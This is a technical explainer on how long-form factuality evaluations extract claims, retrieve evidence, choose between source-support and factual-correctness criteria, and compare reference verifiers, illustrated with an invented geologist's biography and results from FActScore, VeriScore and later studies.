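# Choosing a reference verifier to label factual support in long-form generation evaluations

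## How a long answer becomes a list of labelled claims

A long-form factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, is supported by evidence. Most of these evaluations split the answer into claims, short statements that someone could check one at a time. They then find evidence for each claim and have another model, the reference verifier, decide whether the evidence supports it. The evaluation treats the verifier's verdicts as the correct labels, usually without a person checking them, so the verifier's mistakes directly affect the reported result.

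A single true-or-false verdict works for a one-word answer but badly for a page of prose, because most such pages are partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If one error makes the whole answer count as false, a biography with two thirds of its facts right scores zero, the same as one with a tenth right. Adding a "partly supported" label doesn't help much, because annotators disagree about when it applies.

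Some evaluations still report verdicts on whole answers alongside claim-level results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, uses the share of answers with any error. Counting errors by answer instead of by claim can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's chart of GPT-5's factuality on ChatGPT traffic, the older model o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a higher share of answers containing a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

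### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes this about an invented geologist:

> Maren Holloway was a Canadian geologist from Halifax. She studied at McGill University, joined the national geological survey in 1931 and published a map of the Labrador coast in 1940. The map is a joy to look at. Holloway retired in 1962 and died in Ottawa.

In the first step, extraction, a model rewrites the text as separate claims. Each claim should ideally include the subject's full name, because the verifier receives it without the surrounding paragraph. FActScore's extractor processes one sentence at a time and keeps everything. The extractor in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses neighbouring sentences and keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It would drop the remark about the map being a joy, which leaves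 eight claims.

The next step is to retrieve evidence for checking each claim. FActScore's automated version splits the person's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (word pieces) and gives the verifier the five that best match the claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and collects the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.

The verifier then compares the claim with the evidence and labels it. VeriScore started with three labels: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Annotators found that search results contradicted only 2.8% of 320 claims, so Song and colleagues merged the last two labels into "unsupported".

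In the Holloway example, the evidence is an encyclopedia article. It gives her university as Dalhousie and the year she joined the survey as 1934, and it confirms the other claims. The middle column below shows the labels a careful reader of the whole article would give, and the right-hand column shows the labels from an imperfect verifier given only a few passages.

| Claim about Maren Holloway | Careful reader | Verifier |
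|---|---|---|
| She was Canadian | supported | supported |
| She was a geologist | supported | supported |
| She came from Halifax | supported | supported |
| She studied at McGill University | unsupported | unsupported |
| She joined the survey in 1931 | unsupported | supported |
| She published a map of the Labrador coast in 1940 | supported | supported |
| She retired in 1962 | supported | supported |
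| She died in Ottawa | supported | unsupported |

### Two ways to score the list

FActScore turns such a list into factual precision, the share of claims with the label "supported". For an answer *y* with the set of claims *A* and a knowledge source *C*,

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 when it does not. Holloway's biography scores 6/8, or 0.75. If the extractor had kept the remark about the map and the verifier had rejected it, the score would be 6/9, or 0.67. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. The definition gives every claim the same weight. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source never contradicts itself.

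Precision alone rewards saying little: an answer consisting of "Holloway was a geologist" would score a perfect 1. VeriScore therefore uses F1@K, a measure it took over from SAFE, an earlier evaluation built on web search. Write *S* for the number of supported claims and *N* for the number of all claims. Then

$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

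with a score of 0 when *S* is 0. *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. VeriScore sets it, for each kind of prompt, to the median number of claims its extractor finds across the answers of all the models under test. If that median were 10, Holloway's biography would have a recall of 0.6 and an F1@K of 0.67.

As long as *S* stays below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*). Song and colleagues' medians ran from 11 for everyday chatbot prompts to 32 for a set of fact-seeking questions, with 26 for biographies. With *K* at 26, Holloway's score falls to 12/34, or 0.35. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) sets *K* at 20 and 19 for its two sets of long-form prompts, one of them biographies. With *K* at 20, the same text gets 0.43. Because studies use different values of *K*, their F1@K scores are hard to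 compare even when the verdicts are identical.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, object that *K* depends on the pipeline's extractor and on which models are in the pool, and that padding an answer beyond *K* does not lower its recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces *K* with a reference list of facts drawn from retrieved documents and measures how many of those facts the answer covers.

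Newer pipelines also combine claim extraction with verification. In Wan and colleagues' system, the extractor first judges each claim from memory, and the system searches the web only for claims below a confidence threshold. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. *EAVer* (2026) uses one agent for the whole job, which groups claims by the person or thing they concern and searches when its confidence in any of them is less than high. In designs like these, the reference verifier is the entire pipeline, so an evaluator can't simply replace the part that gives verdicts.

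### Right and wrong verdicts

The verifier in the Holloway example made two mistakes. It accepted the claim about 1931, perhaps because a retrieved passage mentioned her survey work "in the 1930s", and it rejected the claim about Ottawa because the passage on her death never reached it. Sorting all eight verdicts by what the careful reader found gives four outcomes:

| | Verifier labels it supported | Verifier labels it unsupported |
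|---|---|---|
| **Truly supported (6 claims)** | correct acceptance: 5 | false alarm: 1 |
| **Truly unsupported (2 claims)** | miss: 1 | correct rejection: 1 |

Each row gives an error rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly supported claims that the verifier labels unsupported, here 1 in 6. The miss rate is the share of truly unsupported claims that it labels supported, here 1 in 2. "Truly" always refers to a stated criterion, in this case whether the encyclopedia article supports the claim.

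This verifier missed half of the biography's errors, but precision is still 0.75 and F1@K is unchanged, because it labelled six claims supported, the same number as the careful reader. Its one miss and one false alarm cancel out, so the measured error rate (the share of claims the verifier labels unsupported) equals the true error rate.

### FActScore's human labels

Min and colleagues introduced the approach in this form and collected the human labels that make it possible to look for such cancelling in real data. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across nationalities and levels of fame, and asked three systems of the time for a biography of each. InstructGPT split the answers into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, then labelled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant, using only English Wikipedia.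 The work cost about $4 per biography, which is the main reason to want an automated verifier.

Human-labelled precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Two annotators both labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of claims respectively. These agreement rates are not corrected for chance, but they still suggest that the task is well defined for biographies. Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, the most accurate system.

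The published scores count irrelevant claims as failures. Leaving these claims out of the denominator would raise PerplexityAI's precision from 71.5% to about 85%, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Treating Wikipedia as the whole truth also introduces some error. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three.

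### What "under 2%" compares

The paper's abstract reports an automated estimator with "less than a 2% error rate". The paper defines error rate as the gap, in percentage points, between the score from human labels and the score from the estimator's labels. A claim wrongly labelled as supported cancels out one wrongly labelled as unsupported, so the estimator can get more than 2% of its verdicts wrong and still have an error rate below 2%.

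An appendix also reports F1 for finding individual unsupported claims, which combines the share of the estimator's "unsupported" labels that are right with the share of unsupported claims it finds. Each table cell gives the gap in total score, followed by this F1 in brackets. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model, and the "likelihood check" is a second test that a claim must pass, based on how probable its words are given the text of Wikipedia.

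| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 7.5 (52.2) | 8.3 (45.0) | 21.5 (25.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no evidence | 7.1 (61.2) | 7.8 (52.2) | 34.7 (31.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | 14.1 (78.7) | 17.1 (61.9) | 0.1 (51.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and likelihood check | 1.4 (83.2) | 0.4 (70.5) | 9.9 (53.3) |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 39.6 (40.0) | 31.7 (25.4) | 3.3 (25.4) |
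| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 (87.5) | 6.8 (80.2) | 0.8 (65.8) |

The "under 2%" figure matches the smallest gap in each column (1.4, 0.4 and 0.1), but no single estimator stays under 2 points for all three systems. Someone evaluating a new model would need human labels to know which estimator to trust. Random labels give every system a score of about 50%, which is within 8.3 points of the true score for two of the three. On those two, random labels come closer than Inst-LLaMA with retrieval, even though it labels single claims far more accurately. The estimator with the 0.1-point gap ranks ChatGPT (75.4%) above PerplexityAI (71.6%), the reverse of the human ranking.

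ChatGPT with retrieval judges single claims best in every column, but most of its mistakes are accepting claims it should reject, so it overstates precision. Inst-LLaMA with the likelihood check makes more mistakes, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel out when it evaluates InstructGPT and ChatGPT. They don't for PerplexityAI, where its estimate is 9.9 points too low. A plausible reason is that a more accurate system makes fewer unsupported claims that could be wrongly accepted and more supported claims that could be wrongly rejected. If so, errors that cancel out for one model will tend to do so less as models improve.

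Min and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and recommend running both of the leading estimators on a new model and reporting how well they agree. Both estimators ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. That is decent evidence for using them to rank models on biographies, but much weaker evidence about any one label or about other subjects. In a trial with ten prompts about research papers, for example, the gap was 7.4 points.

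Errors can also cancel across subjects. Wan and colleagues report an overall score (their own variant of F1@K) of 0.780 for their pipeline and 0.792 from human annotation. But the pipeline scored biographies far too high, at 0.677 against 0.522, and the other four prompt sets too low, the worst at 0.774 against 0.889.

### What the labels are for

How much it matters that a verifier's mistakes cancel out depends on how an evaluator uses the labels. The most visible use is to report a model's error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in answers to three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, and reports error rates for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant. Only totals count for this use, so the verifier's mistakes do little harm if it wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects.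 But the totals have become small. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five subject areas when it can browse. A verifier that wrongly rejected one supported claim in a hundred could produce a rate that high even if the model made no errors.

Researchers also use labels to grade hallucination detectors, which score each claim by how likely it is to be false. *IUQ* (2026) proposes a detector based on the model's own uncertainty. Its reference labels come from GPT-4o, which reads passages from Wikipedia and labels every claim correct or incorrect. Labelling errors in opposite directions don't cancel out here, because the detector is compared with the labels claim by claim. Each wrong label either penalizes a detector that was right or credits one that was wrong.

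The remaining use is as a training reward. One method that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce rewards a model mainly according to *S*/(1 + *N*), roughly its factual precision with a small bonus for more claims. The reward counts supported claims even when they are irrelevant, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore's labels to mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and trains the model to build its answer from the reliable steps. It then measures the improvement mainly with VeriScore, so if the verifier wrongly accepts a type of claim, training could reward that claim and the test could count it as progress.

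## Deciding what "supported" means

In the Holloway example, a claim counted as supported if the encyclopedia article supported it. Suppose her biography had also said that she played the organ at a church in Ottawa, which an old newspaper confirms but the article doesn't mention. One verifier rejects the claim because nothing in the article backs it up, and another accepts it because it is true. Each verdict is right under one reading of "supported", so which verifier looks more accurate depends on the reading used for the human labels. An evaluator therefore has to choose the criterion before comparing verifiers.

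### Two criteria and where they disagree

Under source support, a claim passes if it follows from a stated body of evidence. Under factual correctness, it passes if it is true of the world, whether or not the evidence mentions it. For a claim *c* and evidence *E*,

$$\text{support}_E(c)=\mathbf{1}[E\models c],\qquad \text{correct}(c)=\mathbf{1}[c\text{ is true}]$$

where *E* ⊨ *c* means that *E* gives a careful reader enough grounds to accept *c*. Evidence can also contradict a claim, or leave it open, which gives six cases:

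| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports it** | both criteria accept | only source support accepts |
| **Evidence leaves it open** | only factual correctness accepts | both reject |
| **Evidence contradicts it** | only factual correctness accepts | both reject |

The claim about the organ belongs in the middle row on the left. FActScore's data contain a similar real claim, in which PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. An annotator marked it not supported. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* lists Arbore among the staff, but Arbore's own page doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues count the label as an annotation error because their criterion was support from English Wikipedia as a whole. The label would have been correct if the criterion had been support from the subject's own page.

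Many benchmarks apply these criteria to whole answers, using a short reference answer *R* as the evidence. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define a label of each kind for an answer *a*, where 1 means that the answer hallucinates. In the notation above, their definitions amount to

$$h_{\text{source}}(a)=\max_{c\text{ in }a}\bigl(1-\text{support}_R(c)\bigr)$$

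$$h_{\text{fact}}(a)=\max_{c\text{ in }a}\,\max\bigl(\text{contra}_R(c),\ \text{specific}(c)\cdot(1-\text{correct}(c))\bigr)$$

where contra is 1 if the reference contradicts the claim, and specific is 1 if the claim states a checkable detail.

Under the first, source support, an answer fails if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't back up. Under the second, a version of factual correctness, an answer fails if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail, such as a wrong date or name. If the reference for the capital of France is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails both, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887". But if the reference for the colour of a clear sky is "blue", then "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails only the first.

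This second definition only approximates truth, because it treats the reference as correct. A correct answer fails if the reference is wrong, and vague statements pass even when they are unhelpful.

### What merging two labels does to the error rate

Three-way schemes separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims with not enough evidence either way. Two-way schemes call both "unsupported". VeriScore's human labels, collected before the merger described earlier, show how much this matters. Of 320 claims, annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. That gives three possible error rates:

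| Counting rule | Errors | Claims counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only contradicted claims are errors | 9 | 320 | 2.8% |
| The same, leaving out inconclusive claims | 9 | 185 | 4.9% |
| Contradicted and inconclusive claims are errors | 144 | 320 | 45.0% |

The right figure for source support is 45%, because the evidence supports none of the 144 claims. The share of false claims could be lower. If the supported and contradicted labels are all correct, it is between 2.8% (if every inconclusive claim is true) and 45% (if every one is false).

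The range is also wide for encyclopedia articles. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million articles from memory. A smaller model then checked claims from a random sample, using the 567 sampled articles whose subjects have a Wikipedia page. It labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable, so the error rate is about 1% if only refuted claims count as errors and about 32% if unverifiable claims count too. Counting unverifiable claims as errors also widens the gap between models. On subjects that not all three tested models covered, GPT-5-mini's share of supported claims is 14.1 points higher than Llama-3.3-70B's, but only 3.7 points higher when unverifiable claims are left out.

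Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the shortfall is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". The corpus grew by following links from one starting article, and the unverifiable share rose from 4% one link away to 43% six links away, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the model invented more details about obscure subjects and Wikipedia had too little on those subjects to contradict them. FActScore's results give some reason to suspect such invention. ChatGPT's human-labelled precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, and the wider web search described earlier rarely found support for the unsupported claims. The true error rate is somewhere between 1% and 32%, but it is not known where.

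Three labels are more informative, but harder to assign consistently, because labellers differ on where to draw the line between "contradicted" and "not enough evidence". Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by cause and classed 7 as "page-level contradiction", often because Wikipedia would surely have mentioned the fact if it were true. Many fact-checking agencies likewise mark a claim as refuted simply because no supporting evidence exists, according to the annotation guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims. Its annotators had to relabel such claims as "not enough evidence".

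Evidence can also seem to contradict a claim when it is about something slightly different. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a verifier for financial claims that first checks that the claim and the evidence concern the same company, period and accounting basis. A quarterly figure can't refute a claim about the full year. In that scheme, only refuted claims can count as errors, not unverified ones.

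The "refuted" label is also difficult for models. To check their verifier, Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 33 of its Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind. The annotator labeled 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable, so at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. *ElementCheck* compares three pipelines on the same 2,468 sentences using balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across labels. Scores range from 0.65 to 0.74 with two labels and from 0.48 to 0.57 with three.

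Part of that drop is automatic, because guessing scores 0.5 with two labels and only 0.33 with three. Even when scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1, VeriScore falls from 0.49 to 0.28, and ElementCheck's own method from 0.48 to 0.36. The two methods are about equal with two labels, but ElementCheck's is clearly better with three, so the number of labels can also affect which verifier an evaluator picks. Collecting three labels keeps both options open, because they can be merged at scoring time, whereas splitting two-way labels later means repeating the work.

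### The same judges under two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much a verifier's labels depend on the criterion in its prompt. They took 300 questions from three question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that need several facts combined) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, giving 900 answers.

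A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and searching the web when that didn't settle a detail. Depending on the model, 38% to 51% of answers were labelled as containing a hallucination. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

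Seven models then judged the same answers under different prompts. The source-support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt counted only contradictions and specific false details as hallucinations, and stated that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference". The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B's answers. Over-labelling is the judge's hallucination rate minus the human annotator's, in percentage points.

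| Judge | Kappa, source-support prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | Over-labelling, source-support prompt | Over-labelling, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | +36.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | +22.3 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | +15.0 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | +12.7 | −4.7 |
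| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | +28.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B (own answers) | 0.370 | 0.303 | +7.7 | −24.0 |

GPT-5.4 changed the most between the two prompts. With the source-support prompt, it flagged 110 of the 166 answers the annotator considered fine (66%) and missed only one of the 134 hallucinations. With the factual-correctness prompt, it flagged 20 of the 166 (12%) and missed 13 hallucinations. On Mistral-7B's answers, it flagged 144 of 147 good answers with the source-support prompt, and its agreement with the annotator was barely better than chance (kappa 0.021). With the factual-correctness prompt, kappa rose to 0.619.

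Claude Opus 4.7 changed little between the two prompts and had close to the best agreement under either. The study doesn't identify the reason, but GPT-5.4 may have applied the source-support definition literally, while Opus let harmless additions pass. This is plausible because a simpler baseline, a model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another, also flagged nearly everything when given the reference and the answer, with kappas between 0.025 and 0.053.

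If so, GPT-5.4's 0.306 reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the labels rather than a weak judge. The human labels mark only factual correctness. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher than Opus against human labels for source support, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect any.

The two prompts also differ in layout, since the factual-correctness prompt includes a decision tree. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a decision-tree version of the source-support prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers:

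| Kappa with human labels | Short prompt | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Source support** | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| **Factual correctness** | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The choice of criterion matters far more than how elaborately the prompt explains it. Switching between source support and factual correctness changed 30% of the labels with the short prompts and 34% with the decision trees. Switching between a short prompt and a decision tree changed only 10% under source support and 4% under factual correctness. In the main experiment, a third prompt with extra rules for edge cases brought no consistent improvement.

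Outside knowledge still confounds the comparison between the two criteria. The source-support prompts forbid it, while the factual-correctness prompts require it, because a reference of a few words isn't enough to check an added date. The prompt supplies no further evidence, so the judge presumably relies on what it learned in training. The higher kappas therefore depend partly on that training, and might not hold for subjects it covered poorly.

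### Removing the extra detail

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should stop the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had judged free of hallucinations. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened each answer to its core by only deleting words. People then checked that the core still gave the same answer, and rejected two of the 140. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

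GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the source-support prompt. It flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The verdict changed from hallucinated to fine for 45 answers and the reverse for only 4. Extra detail explains more than half of these false alarms, but the remaining 32 have some other cause. Some of the answers whose verdicts changed had opened with remarks about being an AI assistant, which no reference answer would support. A long-form pipeline that extracts only verifiable claims would drop such remarks before they reached the verifier.

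That is one of several reasons why applying these results to long answers is an inference. The study covers short question answering. No answer could exceed 128 tokens, and 258 of the 900 broke off at their length limit. In a long-form evaluation, an unsupported detail makes one claim fail instead of the whole answer, and the evidence is usually a page or a set of search results, which omits fewer true details. Both differences should make the effect smaller. But long answers also contain many more details, and *LLMpedia*'s 30.5% shows that even a full Wikipedia article leaves many details unsettled. The effect probably has the same direction in long answers, but its size has to be measured again.

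Length itself made judging harder. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers up to 32 tokens long but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

### When a judge ignores the stated criterion

Writing a criterion into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. All seven judges passed a six-case test of the factual-correctness rules, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers. A model that follows a definition on a few easy examples may not follow it on real material.

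Models also tend to grade by their own answer to a question instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructed judge models to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instruction but often didn't when the two conflicted. Step-by-step reasoning, added examples and more detailed instructions did not fix the problem.

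Newer models may be better at this. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight main settings. *Task Matters* (2025) also found GPT-4o rejecting answers that fit the supplied text but not the facts, and warns that stronger models could be worse. But it bases that warning on GPT-5.2's performance on a different task, so Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 as a judge should count for more. Either way, a verifier meant to measure source support may be partly measuring factual correctness. An evaluator can check for this by altering a date or name in the evidence for some claims and seeing whether the verdicts change.

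### Which criterion suits which task

Source support suits summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, because the user has been promised an answer from those documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a system that answers "William Shakespeare" when asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, although the document it retrieved mentions only *Hamlet*. The answer is right, but the user can't check it against the source, and answering from memory will produce errors whenever the model's memory is wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, accordingly have annotators separate "Contradicted" from "Not Mentioned" and then count both as unfaithful. They argue that this also catches factual errors, as long as the source is accurate.

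Source support is also more practical to judge than truth, because two people who read the same page can settle whether it supports a claim, while a search for the truth has no clear stopping point. Min and colleagues chose source support even for biographies written from memory, reasoning that sources conflict and that truth should be judged relative to a source users trust.

For open questions, where nobody has supplied a document, factual correctness is a better target than source support because the user mostly wants to know whether the answer is true. Scoring by source support penalizes a model for true claims that the evaluator's source doesn't include, and the penalty is largest for detailed answers and obscure subjects.

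No verifier can observe truth directly, so it checks whether a wider body of evidence, such as the web, supports a claim. It also needs a rule for claims the evidence doesn't resolve. Even the human labels in Valjakka and colleagues' study record what an annotator could establish from the reference and public sources. An evaluation of factual correctness should therefore specify its evidence as precisely as an evaluation of source support does, and report unresolved claims separately instead of counting them all as false.

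### A definition for both the prompt and the guideline

Using the same text to define the labels in the verifier's prompt and the annotators' guideline avoids disagreements caused by different wording. The example below defines three labels for source support and borrows from two published sets of instructions. Under the human guideline in *VeriTrail* (2025), a claim is supported if the articles state or strongly imply it, and annotators should not settle conflicts by deciding which article seems more credible. Under the judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), written for clinical claims, the judge may use the question as context but never as evidence, and resolves genuine ties by giving the claim less credit.

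The labeler judges each claim using only the evidence supplied with it, not outside knowledge, however certain. The labeler may read the question and the original answer to work out who or what the claim is about, but they do not count as evidence. A claim is *supported* if the evidence states or strongly implies every part of it, even in different words. It is *contradicted* if the evidence states or strongly implies that at least one part is false, after the labeler has checked that both concern the same person or thing, the same period and the same quantity. All other claims are labeled *not enough evidence*. These include claims with a part that the evidence never mentions, even if the labeler would expect it to, and claims on which the evidence conflicts with itself, since the labeler does not decide which source is more credible. A labeler who cannot decide between *supported* and another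 label chooses the other label and marks the claim as uncertain.

Under this definition, the claim that Holloway started at the survey in 1931 is contradicted, because the article gives 1934, and the claim that she played the organ has too little evidence to judge. Both count as unsupported when the evaluator calculates precision. To measure factual correctness instead, an evaluator would specify which sources may be used, have the verifier or annotator search further whenever the supplied evidence doesn't settle a claim, and separately report the share of claims that remain unsettled. Claims with more than one reasonable reading need an additional rule.

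## Fixing the claims and the evidence before comparing verifiers

Even with a written definition of "supported", a verifier's labels depend on how each claim is worded and which passages the verifier reads. Suppose two pipelines, each with its own extractor and search, check the same model, and one labels 10% of the model's claims unsupported while the other labels 20%. The second pipeline's verifier may be stricter, but its extractor may also have written vaguer claims, or its search may have missed pages that the first one found, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

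For an answer *y*, an extractor *X*, a retriever *R* and a verdict model *V*, the measured error rate is

$$m(y)=\frac{1}{|X(y)|}\sum_{c\in X(y)}\mathbf{1}[\,V(c,R(c))=\text{unsupported}\,]$$

Replacing one pipeline with another changes *X*, *R* and *V* together. To compare verdict models, an evaluator keeps *X* and *R* constant:

1. Run one extractor once over all the answers, and save each claim with the question and the sentence it came from.
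2. Check a sample of claims against those sentences, and fix the faults before any verifier sees them.
3. Run one retriever once for each claim. Save the text of the passages, not just the links, in the order the verifier will read them, along with the query and the date.
4. Give every candidate the same claims, passages and instructions. Save its whole reply as well as its label.
5. Run at least one candidate twice, to see how many labels change when nothing else does.

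Saving the claims matters because extracting them again can produce a different list. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half had identical claim lists both times. They also evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, and its scores differed by 1.5 points, while the improvement they were trying to confirm was only about 2.7 points.

Saving the passages matters because web pages change and disappear. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore stored complete web pages and checked the answers of twelve models against them. Pages collected for one set of answers may not cover what another model writes, but this isn't a problem when comparing verifiers, since the claims stay the same.

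### Extraction faults that look like verifier errors

If the extractor has dropped something, the verdict can be right for the claim and wrong for the answer.

The simplest case is a claim with an unresolved reference, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify the film (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*). A verifier that guesses may look more accurate than a cautious one, which rejects the claim.

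Lost qualifiers are harder to notice because the claim still reads well. One answer examined in the VeriFact paper said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more *if* demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The extractor kept the drop but left out the condition. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulation of something else, and the verifier would then reject a claim the original sentence never made.

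Keeping every qualifier in one claim also has a drawback, because one wrong qualifier makes the whole claim unsupported. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text that places France in Europe and puts its population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims from this text, so a wrong year would reduce precision to 1/2. TriQua counts the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so precision would be 3/4 even though the verifier caught the same error.

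Two people can also share a name. Metropolitansky and Larson start from a sentence about Miller, "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", which an extractor might shorten to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building designer called John Miller supports that claim. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the same problem in whole biographies, where each claim is true of someone but no single person fits them all. Its 500 test names come from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and have an average of 4.6 entries each. Saving an identifier for the subject with each claim, such as the address of the right Wikipedia page, would help prevent these mix-ups.

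Some extracted text isn't a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The quoted phrase may be John's view or the writer's gloss. Evidence can make opinions harder to filter out. *ContextClaim* (2026) tests models that decide whether a statement is checkable using Wikipedia text as context. Of the statements wrongly accepted as checkable, 27% were opinions and calls to action, which were accepted because they named real people or things and so retrieved real articles. Amatya and colleagues also found bare song titles labelled as supported claims, and near-duplicates such as "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" counted separately.

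### Measuring extraction quality

Metropolitansky and Larson check three properties of the claims. Entailment means that the claims follow from the source text. Coverage means that they include its checkable content and leave out the rest. To test the third property, decontextualization, the researchers have a model write a version of the claim with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately, and the researchers see whether the verdict changes. They use this test because people answer inconsistently when asked whether a claim "has enough context".

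The table gives results for four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method. The last column adds up the two outcomes in which the verdict changed, with Google used for the searches.

| Extractor | Claims | Entailed | Coverage (F1) | Verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 83.7 | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 62.5 | 11.9% |
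| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 57.3 | 12.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 56.2 | 13.0% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, but they leave out 44% of the checkable details. SAFE's claims leave out only 13%, but they explicitly include most of the uncheckable material. Error rates from different extractors therefore describe different sets of statements, even with the same verifier.

The last column shows that about one verdict in eight depends on missing context or on what the search happened to return. In 4.5–5.9% of cases, the short claim failed and the fuller version passed. The fuller version implies the short one, so the short claim should have passed too, and the search is probably why it didn't. Some of the other verdict changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

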